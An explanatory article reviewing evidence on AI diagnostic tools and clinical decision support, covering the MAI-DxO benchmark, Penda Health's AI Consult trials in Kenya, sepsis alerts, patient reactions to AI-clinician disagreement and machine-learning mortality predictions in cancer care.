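Microsoft researchers first described the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. A doctor or an AI started with two or three sentences about the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and then committed to one diagnosis. A separate language model held the full case file and released only the findings that the doctor or AI requested. If the original case didn't include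 a test, this model made up a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic. Another language model graded the diagnoses, and its grades mostly matched those of physicians on a sample.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the work for consistency. In the 2025 version, which ran on o3, the panel diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly and ordered care costing an estimated $2,397 per case. American and British physicians with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 20% correctly, at $2,963 per case. Without the panel, o3 was right 78.6% of the time at $7,850 per case, so the panel mainly saved money, and the underlying model accounted for most of the lead over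 the doctors.

The *Science* version made the comparison fairer. MAI-DxO scored 83%, while doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The 36% is the better guide, since doctors can normally look things up when a case baffles them. The doctors were also generalists, and a hospital would usually refer such a patient to a specialist or a team. On records from American emergency departments, the gap was narrower, with MAI-DxO at 80% and doctors at 47%.

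Another 2026 study in *Science* found a smaller lead for AI over physicians on emergency cases. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real patients. Its diagnoses were correct or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). In one case, the model correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained their symptoms, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

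Nobody checked the AI's work in these comparisons, but the results show what would happen if doctors checked it in the most obvious way, by making their own diagnosis and preferring it whenever the two differed. Out of 100 journal cases, MAI-DxO gets 83 right, and doctors with reference materials get 36 right. Even if those 36 included all 17 cases that MAI-DxO missed, the doctors would correct 17 errors but introduce 64 new ones, because MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed all 64 of the cases they got wrong.

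Sensible doctors would overrule the AI only for a specific reason, such as a fact about the patient that isn't in the record, or a citation to a test that nobody ordered. A doctor who could never have named a rare disease may still notice such a mistake. But a doctor who merely finds the AI's diagnosis surprising has a weak reason to reject it, because the surprising answer is often correct in cases like these.

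A clinician's check can help much more when the AI is less accurate. The OpenAI model in the emergency study was wrong about a third of the time, even with close answers counted as correct. At that error rate, a clinician who corrected 40% of its mistakes could overturn almost 20% of its correct answers and still reduce the total number of errors.

### Doctors and AI working on the same case

Doctors using an AI don't always do better than the AI alone. An American trial published in 2024 randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 or only their usual resources on written cases. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The model is now old, but the trial shows that doctors can have access to a better answer and not use it. The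 same can happen in real clinics, as when some clinicians in Kenya ignored an AI's alerts.

Much of the advice on checking concerns whether the doctor or the AI should assess the patient first. In the skin study, doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. In a 2026 review that Bihorac cites, W. Michael Brode recommends that doctors assess the patient before they consult an AI, and asks developers to build that step into their software.

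Two trials have found no gain in accuracy when physicians give their own opinion before the AI does. Everett and colleagues (2026), a team from Stanford and Microsoft, had 70 American physicians work through written cases with an AI. The physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when they did, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the other trial, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with help from an AI that became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not make them more accurate overall.

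The order did change what the AI produced in Everett's trial. The researchers examined 58 exchanges in which the physician and the AI had each listed possible diagnoses. When the AI saw the physician's list first, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the lists shared all three diagnoses only 3% of the time. If a doctor tells an AI what they suspect and it agrees, they may think they have an independent second opinion even though the AI has partly repeated theirs.

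Agreement between a doctor and an AI is better evidence when each reaches a conclusion separately. Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, suggests that a hospital buying a diagnostic tool ask for a demonstration in which the doctor and the AI each record an impression before either is given the other's. The hospital can then see what happens when they disagree.

With confirmed diagnoses to compare against, such a test would also measure *c* and *f* for that hospital's own staff and patients, but it would need many cases. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 patients provide only 50 errors. If clinicians catch 20 of them, the estimated catch rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, so the test would need even more patients to show whether checking still helps.

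### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

All these numbers can change as clinicians get used to a tool, and a trial that lasts an afternoon doesn't measure that change. Some clinicians may stop looking closely after the tool has been right hundreds of times, or start to ignore it after many false alarms. Others may learn which of its answers to trust.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed how people's behavior changes with repeated use. The paper treats a tool's overall effect as the sum of its effect on first use and the further effect of growing used to it. In a hypothetical example, a tool could raise doctors' accuracy by five points on first use, then lower it by eight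 as they became careless. A short trial would support adopting this tool, even though it would eventually make doctors three points less accurate.

The paper also defines a "skilling effect", the difference between people who lose a tool after using it for a while and people who never had it. A negative effect would mean users had lost some of their skill. To measure it, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some clinicians always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop at randomly chosen times.

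The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced an AI that points out adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

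A drop of six points is large enough to matter, because a missed adenoma may later become a cancer. But the researchers compared two periods and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so they did not measure a skilling effect in Wang and Baiocchi's sense. Critics noted that the doctors also did many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, and tired doctors may miss more. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. The study is a good reason to run a proper trial, but it doesn't establish that the AI caused the decline.

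Students may be at greater risk than experienced doctors because they could fail to acquire the skill at all. Bihorac describes a randomized trial by Fan and colleagues (2026) with fourth-year medical students in China. Some could ask an AI for answers, some used an AI that made them explain their reasoning and gave no answers, and some had no AI. A week after the tools were withdrawn, all the students tried one difficult case. Among those who had used only the reasoning prompts, 24.6% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI.

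On this test, even students given ready-made answers did no worse than those without AI. The evidence is limited, since it rests on a single case and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students who entered the trial. But it suggests that AI's effect on skill depends on how the software works. A hospital that wants doctors who can still catch an AI's mistakes in ten years might have its trainees use a version that prompts them for their reasoning before showing an answer.

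## How do clinicians and patients respond to AI advice in working clinics?

Most of the experiments on checking AI advice used written cases, with no patient present and no one waiting. In a clinic, a clinician may be too busy to read the advice, or may receive it after the patient has left for the pharmacy. The most detailed evidence on the use of AI advice in practice comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi that has used a tool called AI Consult since 2024.

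AI Consult reverses the usual arrangement, in which clinicians check the software's output. The clinician makes the diagnosis, the software checks for mistakes, and the clinician decides whether to change anything. The tool can therefore help patients only if clinicians act on its feedback.

### How AI Consult works

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for about three years and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. The officer records the visit on a computer, and after each part, such as the history or the diagnosis, a large language model checks the record so far and returns a color. Green means it found no problem. Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning about a possibly serious problem. The officer must acknowledge the warning before continuing but does not have to follow it.

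Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

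*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether the tool helps patients in general, run at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who had learned something from an alert would still know it when treating the next patient. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best available models.

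### Why the trial does not show a benefit

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

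Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. However, after adjusting for which clinic patients attended and which officer they saw, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favors the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but a likely reason is that the two groups were split differently across clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 1,088 and 401. If officers with the tool saw more of their patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, the pooled percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The made-up figures below show how this can happen.

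| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

In this example, patients do better with the tool at each clinic (odds ratios of 0.74 and 0.80). They do worse overall only because most patients with the tool attend clinic A, where treatment fails more often.

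Neither the raw nor the adjusted result from the trial shows that AI Consult helped. The raw percentage of treatment failures was slightly higher with the tool. The adjusted odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with much lower odds of failure or slightly higher ones. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public described a "23% decrease" in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the reduction in the adjusted odds, and the raw number of failures was higher with the tool.

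The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would require a trial of about 139,000 people.

The study was also too small to rule out rare harms. Six patients died and 27 went to the hospital during the study, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult. In the group with the tool, 14 patients died or went to the hospital, compared with 17 in the group without it, but chance could easily explain that difference.

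### Red alerts that officers did not follow

The result may have been weak partly because officers often did not fully follow good advice. The panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, another 42.4% mostly so, and only 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. But officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

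This is under-reliance, and much of it came from officers following only part of the advice. Officers rejected only 232 alerts outright, so in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions they had followed the alert at least partly. For instance, an officer might change a drug as the alert recommended but not order the accompanying test.

The physicians on the panel had time to study the record, while the officers had a median of 11 minutes for the whole visit with a patient. Advice can also be safe and appropriate but of little use. Njeri said she found the recommendations seldom wrong but helpful about half the time. An officer may also know something the record leaves out, such as that the patient cannot afford a test.

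A newer model would probably give better advice, but if officers already don't fully act on most good red alerts, better advice alone may not change much. It could help indirectly if officers saw fewer pointless warnings and took the rest more seriously.

### Getting clinicians to use the tool

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024 (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Clinicians mostly used it for difficult or unclear cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Skipping familiar cases seems a sensible way to save time, but a clinician who is confidently wrong will not ask for help, so Penda made the next version run automatically.

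An automatic tool can cause alert fatigue, where people stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many unnecessary ones. Penda's staff found several causes when they tested the new version. Early on, the tool gave red alerts for missing details of a patient's history that the clinics did not routinely record, so staff loosened the criteria. Acknowledging one alert could also trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. Staff added the green checkmark because clinicians had been waiting in case a warning was coming.

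In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when Penda gave the automatic version to about half its clinicians in early 2025. They report 39,849 visits, but the two groups they compare total 39,579. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown, so the researchers could count how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert.

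At first, the alerts made almost no difference. Whether or not clinicians could see them, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then made the software faster and started a campaign to get clinicians to use it. Colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians who were ignoring alerts, and managers told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. Many were surprised by their ranking. The rate of unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

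Physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool, relative to those without it.

| Type of error | First month | After the campaign began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
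| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the differences in diagnosis and treatment were small enough to be due to chance. They became clear only after the coaching campaign started. But Penda did not randomize the campaign, and clinicians were also getting used to a tool that had just become faster, so the study cannot show how much the coaching contributed.

Many errors remained despite these reductions. The researchers estimated that the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. Given the 12.7% relative reduction, this implies that the raters still found a treatment error in roughly half the visits where clinicians had the tool. That rate is uncertain, however, because the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyze it.

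Clinicians may also have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access and did not fall among those without it. Clinicians with access may have become better at diagnosis and avoided some problems before the software pointed them out, which would be the opposite of the loss of skill that researchers feared in colonoscopy. Or they may have learned what to type to avoid a warning.

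The campaign did not persuade every clinician. Among those who left the most red alerts unresolved, the rate of unresolved alerts rose again toward the end. Some complaints about the alerts were reasonable. One clinician kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting up everything taken by mouth.

The later randomized trial added no incentives or enforcement to make officers use AI Consult, which may help explain why they left so many alerts unused. Officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool before, because the button version had been available throughout Penda in 2024 and the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended. If they remembered what they had learned from earlier alerts, the trial would have underestimated the benefit of introducing AI Consult to a clinic that had never had it.

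Two patients in the 2025 study died after visits in which the clinician did not see, or may not have seen, the tool's alerts. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit during which the tool repeatedly recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The visit took place early on, when red alerts did not always appear reliably, and Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group, where the tool produced several red alerts but did not show them to the clinician. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable.

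### Whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad

Persuading clinicians to follow more alerts helps patients only if the alerts are right or the clinicians can spot the wrong ones. Evidence from the 2024 version of AI Consult gives reason to doubt that clinicians can spot them. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had asked the tool for detailed advice. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of these visits. But in the 115 visits where the advice included something potentially harmful, they adopted that part fully in 25 cases and partly in 42.

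The same clinicians showed both under-reliance and automation bias, ignoring most of the advice but accepting more than half of the harmful recommendations. These usually involved an inappropriate drug or omitted an important possible diagnosis. According to follow-up, none of the harmful advice had injured a patient.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested clinicians' judgment more directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, then received a language model's comments and could revise the plan. A physician who had not seen either plan examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without being told which was which. The advice never affected treatment, so the health workers may have accepted it more readily than they would have if it had.

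The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They said the advice had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians, however, found some error in 64% of the original plans and in only about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could easily be chance. The revised plans left out a necessary drug slightly less often, but they included more tests that the physicians thought were useless.

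The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as toward it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Their review was a weak check on the model if they rejected good and bad recommendations almost equally often.

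### Whether better notes mean better care

The Nigerian study also raises doubts about how researchers judge AI advice. Academic physicians reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients. The researchers had picked these patients because the original plan looked especially harmful or because the revision had changed its rating a lot. The reviewers found errors about 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals. The physicians who had examined these patients saw an improvement of only about four points, which was not statistically significant.

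Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model recommended more treatment for them, which the academics valued more than the clinic's physicians did. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up a more demanding treatment. The study cannot settle who was right, but it shows that a doctor who saw the patient may not find a plan much better even when reviewers who have not met the patient do.

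Laboratory tests, a more objective measure, showed mixed results. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more anemia and urinary infection tests that came back negative. They did not find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

Most of the evidence that AI Consult improves care in Kenya comes from written records. In the randomized trial, reviewers of 2,000 visits rated officers with the tool more highly on diagnosis (adjusted odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plans (1.71). But a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes will make their reasoning look better even when they treat the patient the same way. The trial found no clear difference in how officers treated high blood pressure or malnutrition, or in whether they prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever. Officers with the tool spent about 15 US cents less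 per patient on antibiotics, which exceeded the four cents per visit it cost to run the model.

The review of red alerts has the same problem. Like the academics in Nigeria, the panel judged the advice from summaries and records, so what the officers saw in the patient could have justified more of their decisions than the panel allowed. This is unlikely to explain all 716 decisions the panel rejected, but there may be less under-reliance than the review suggests.

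Patients' reports of how they fared are also an imperfect measure. In the 2025 study at Penda, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better eight days later, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if a clinician had given them an inappropriate drug (7.9%) than if all their drugs were appropriate (12.3%). If an AI's advice leads a clinician not to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient may be less satisfied and more likely to go to another clinic.

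### Older hospital alerts

Hospitals had similar problems with alerts before language models. Alerts commonly targeted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment saves lives. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent test found that the widely used sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health records company, detected only 33% of cases and that just 12% of its alerts were correct. That is about seven false alarms for every correct one, which gives clinicians good reason to stop reading the alerts.

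A sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins did better in a study of more than 590,000 patients at five hospitals. When clinicians responded within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. But the study did not randomize how quickly clinicians responded. They may have acted fastest when the diagnosis was obvious and the patient easier to treat, so the alert may not have caused the whole difference.

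Randomized trials show that sepsis alerts can speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that an AI alert at a hospital in Thailand raised the proportion of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median patient got them only four minutes sooner. In another trial, the alert went to a pharmacist as well as appearing in the patient's record, and the median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of the hospital over the next four weeks. Giving a second person the job of responding may have made the warning harder to overlook.

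A 2026 Korean study, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, covered hospitals that introduced an alert at different times. Among patients with sepsis, 6.7% died in the hospital when the alert was in use, compared with 9.8% under standard care, and the difference remained after statistical adjustment. But patients with an alert did not get stronger antibiotics or intensive care significantly sooner, so it is unclear how the software would have prevented deaths. The hospitals may have improved in other ways over the same period.

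Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, show that a correct warning can still do harm. They detect changes in a routine blood test. In a 2021 trial, patients at non-teaching hospitals were more likely to die when their clinicians received an alert, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*. The trial's researchers thought the harm was real and suggested unnecessary intravenous fluids as one possible but unproven cause, according to the review *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*. The alert did not make kidney injury more likely to worsen. Across all the studies in the review, alerts led to more consultations with kidney specialists and more dialysis but no clear reduction in deaths.

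*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 more recent randomized trials. The 15 that tested AI that predicts risks or supports clinicians' decisions had mixed results, which depended on how well the tool fitted into clinicians' work. AI that reads images and other medical signals improved diagnosis more consistently, perhaps because it can mark a suspicious spot while the clinician is already looking for one.

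### What patients noticed

Patients in the Kenyan trial were equally satisfied whether or not their officer had AI Consult. Among the 826 who completed a survey, the median satisfaction score was 4 in both groups, and 95% thought their visit had been the right length. Researchers had told all the patients beforehand that clinicians would use an AI tool. But patients never saw its screen or knew which group their officer was in, and the officer did all the explaining.

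The result therefore shows that an officer can use AI without making visits worse for patients, but not how patients feel about advice they know came from an AI. Patients also could not tell when their officer had overruled the AI, which is when trust might suffer most.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

The evidence on how patients react when AI and clinicians disagree comes from vignette experiments, in which no participant's own health was at stake. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025), 1,606 American adults imagined having a scan to screen for lung cancer, then read a report and a follow-up conversation with a radiologist. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions and asked them to rate their agreement with the radiologist's recommendation on a six-point scale.

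| What the participants read | Average agreement with the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone recommends another scan in six months | 4.57 |
| AI and radiologist both recommend another scan in six months | 4.55 |
| AI recommends waiting, radiologist recommends more tests now | 4.63 |
| AI recommends more tests now, radiologist recommends waiting | 4.01 |

Disagreement lowered confidence only when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI. Participants were then also less likely to recommend the radiologist to family and friends. This is understandable, because a patient who has read that a tumor might be dangerous will find it hard to wait six months. Average agreement still stayed above the middle of the scale, so the radiologist kept most of their credibility.

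People's general attitudes to treatment also mattered. Those who usually want as much medical care as possible agreed more with a radiologist who recommended extra tests. Those who prefer less care disagreed with that radiologist but were not significantly keener on one who recommended waiting against the AI's advice.

*AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (Penn State, 2026) describes another experiment, in which participants consulted a simulated online doctor called Dr. Alex and an AI chatbot then supported or disputed the doctor's recommendation. Participants became more confident in the recommendation when the chatbot agreed, and saw the medical question as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier when it disagreed. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. Because an AI played the doctor, the experiment is a weak guide to how patients would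 judge a physician they know.

The researchers suggest that doctors explain why the AI might be wrong, for example because its training data included few people like the patient. That gives the patient a reason to accept the doctor's judgment. They also suggest a vaguer approach, in which the doctor mentions that a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring. This may protect trust, but partly because the doctor doesn't tell the patient that the AI's conclusion differed from the doctor's. A patient who later finds both opinions on a portal could feel misled.

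If real patients react as Madanay's participants did, doctors have more to lose by dismissing an AI's warning than by ordering another test. Even a radiologist who correctly recognizes a false alarm may lose some of the patient's confidence. That could encourage doctors to accept warnings they would otherwise reject, including false alarms that a human check is supposed to catch.

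## What happens when a prediction of death goes to the doctor and not to the patient?

Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past records, can estimate how likely a patient is to die within the next few months. According to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, such predictions are the most studied use of the technology in palliative care, which treats the symptoms of serious illness and helps patients plan. A hospital with these estimates must decide who sees them. It could show patients a percentage, as portals do with blood test results. The University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics instead use the estimates to prompt doctors to talk with patients, who are not shown the score.

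### How the Pennsylvania system works

Oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months, according to research cited in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020). Most people with cancer die without any record of discussing their goals and the treatment they would want. The Pennsylvania system uses an algorithm to find patients at risk, then encourages their clinicians to have a serious illness conversation with them.

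1. Every Thursday morning, the algorithm reads the electronic records of patients with appointments in the following week and estimates each one's risk of dying within 180 days.
2. Each clinician gets an email with the number of serious illness conversations they recorded in the past four weeks and a comparison with their peers.
3. The email links to a secure list of up to six of the clinician's patients, chosen for having the highest risk. Patients whose risk is below 10% never appear on it.
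4. The clinician can tick a box to turn off the reminder for any patient on the list.
5. Otherwise, the clinician gets a text message on the morning of the appointment, suggesting a conversation.

The list describes these people as patients "who may benefit" from a conversation. It shows who they are and whether anyone has already had one with them, but the published description does not mention a percentage. All the clinicians had trained with a structured guide to these conversations. The software suggests whom to talk to, but a person does all the explaining and supporting, and nothing reaches the patient unless the clinician acts.

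### What changed in the clinics

The researchers tested the system by starting it in clinics at different times, in random order. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after 40 weeks for 20,506 patients. The last four rows of the table cover only patients who died.

| Outcome | Without the system | With the system |
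|---|---|---|
| Conversation recorded, appointments with flagged patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversation recorded, other appointments | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Entered hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Died in the hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |

Conversations with flagged patients became four times as common, but the system may not have caused all of the increase. More clinics had it in the later weeks, so any general rise in these conversations over time would make it look more effective than it was. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 4.5. Adjusting for clinic and time period lowers the ratio to 2.62 (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 3.72), which is still a large effect.

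About 60% of the conversations recorded while the system was running were with patients the algorithm had not flagged. Clinicians may have got used to thinking about prognosis. The weekly emails also counted conversations with any patient, which gave clinicians a reason to start one with anybody.

The evidence that the system reduced late drug treatment is weaker. Without the system, 24 of the 231 patients who died received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 72 of 957 with it. The raw odds ratio is about 0.70 and the adjusted one is 0.25, so the estimated effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Among flagged patients, whom the system was meant to help most, late treatment fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, and chance could explain the difference. The trial found no clear change in hospice use, intensive care or deaths in the hospital.

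This trial did not measure whether the conversations upset or comforted patients. An earlier randomized trial of the same conversation guide found less anxiety and depression among patients with cancer, and most research on telling patients a prognosis has not found lasting harm. But a doctor who raises the subject because of that morning's text message may be less prepared than one who had planned the conversation, and this trial can't show whether that matters.

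### Why the flag would mislead a patient

Suppose the clinics had sent the algorithm's flag to patients. The trial's own figures show what it would have been worth to them.

| | Died by the end of follow-up | Did not die | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 795 | 1,466 | 2,261 |
| Not flagged | 622 | 17,623 | 18,245 |
| All patients | 1,417 | 19,089 | 20,506 |

Only 35% of the flagged patients died by the end of follow-up. If every flagged patient had received a message about a high risk of death, it would have terrified 1,466 people who did not die in that time. Of the 1,417 patients who did die, 622 (44%) would have had no warning, and some might have taken the silence as good news.

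These figures are an inexact test of a six-month prediction, because the researchers followed some patients for longer than 180 days and others for less. In a later trial of the Pennsylvania system, 773 of 4,450 flagged patients (17%) died during follow-up, which makes the flag look even less like a prediction of death.

Flagged patients were about ten times as likely to die as the others, so the algorithm does not necessarily predict poorly, despite its many false alarms. The false alarms follow from the 10% threshold, since a patient exactly at that threshold has a 90% chance of being alive six months later. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the deaths.

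A low threshold for flagging patients makes sense when the result is a conversation. If a doctor asks a patient about their goals and the patient then lives for years, the conversation took some time but may still have been useful. Manz and colleagues consider such conversations appropriate at any stage of cancer. The same wrong prediction does much more harm if the patient is told that they will probably die soon.

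Giving patients the percentage would be more honest than giving them the flag, because the flag covers very different risks. In the first 20 weeks of the trial, about half of the flagged appointments had a predicted risk between 20% and roughly 55%. But a patient who reads "35%" on a portal still has to work out what it means for them and what to do about it. A doctor can explain the number and correct it with facts missing from the record.

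### Why most flagged patients still had no conversation

Even with the system running, clinicians recorded no conversation at 3,255 of 3,765 appointments with flagged patients, or 86%. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because one patient may have several appointments and need only one conversation, and some doctors probably talked to patients without filling in the form. But 69% of the patients who died after the system started had no conversation on record.

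The weak point was therefore the human step, as in Kenya, where clinical officers made only partial use of good alerts. Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, told Relias Media in *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that the increase was "mainly driven by a small number of physicians" who believed in the system. Others doubted the algorithm because it had flagged patients they did not think were at high risk. With a 10% threshold, there would have been many such patients. But a doctor who waits until a patient is obviously dying loses the time the early warning was meant to provide.

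A better prediction might not change what oncologists recommend. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 oncologists read about three imaginary patients with advanced lung cancer and estimated how long each would live. They then saw an AI's estimate and answered again. An answer counted as accurate if it was within a third of a benchmark survival time. Accuracy rose from 55% to about 76%, but the share of cases in which the oncologists recommended a planning conversation or palliative care changed by only about one percentage point.

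The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the AI was hypothetical and the researchers had centered its estimates on the benchmark, so doctors who copied it were bound to score well. Accuracy hardly changed when the AI only compared a patient with the doctor's other patients. The lack of any effect on decisions is more informative, but some oncologists may have had no reason to change their advice, since there is good evidence for early palliative care in advanced lung cancer whatever the exact prognosis.

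### Prompting patients as well as doctors

If doctors hesitate to start the conversation, patients could start it instead. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, tested this at Pennsylvania with 4,450 patients whose predicted risk of death was at least 10%. All of their clinicians got text reminders. The researchers randomly assigned some clinical teams to also get weekly comparisons with their peers, and some patients to get a three-question survey meant to prepare them for the conversation before their appointment. The survey did not include their risk score.

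| What was added to the text reminders | Patients with a recorded conversation within six months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2% |
| Comparisons for clinicians | 11.5% |
| Survey for patients | 11.5% |
| Both | 14.1% |

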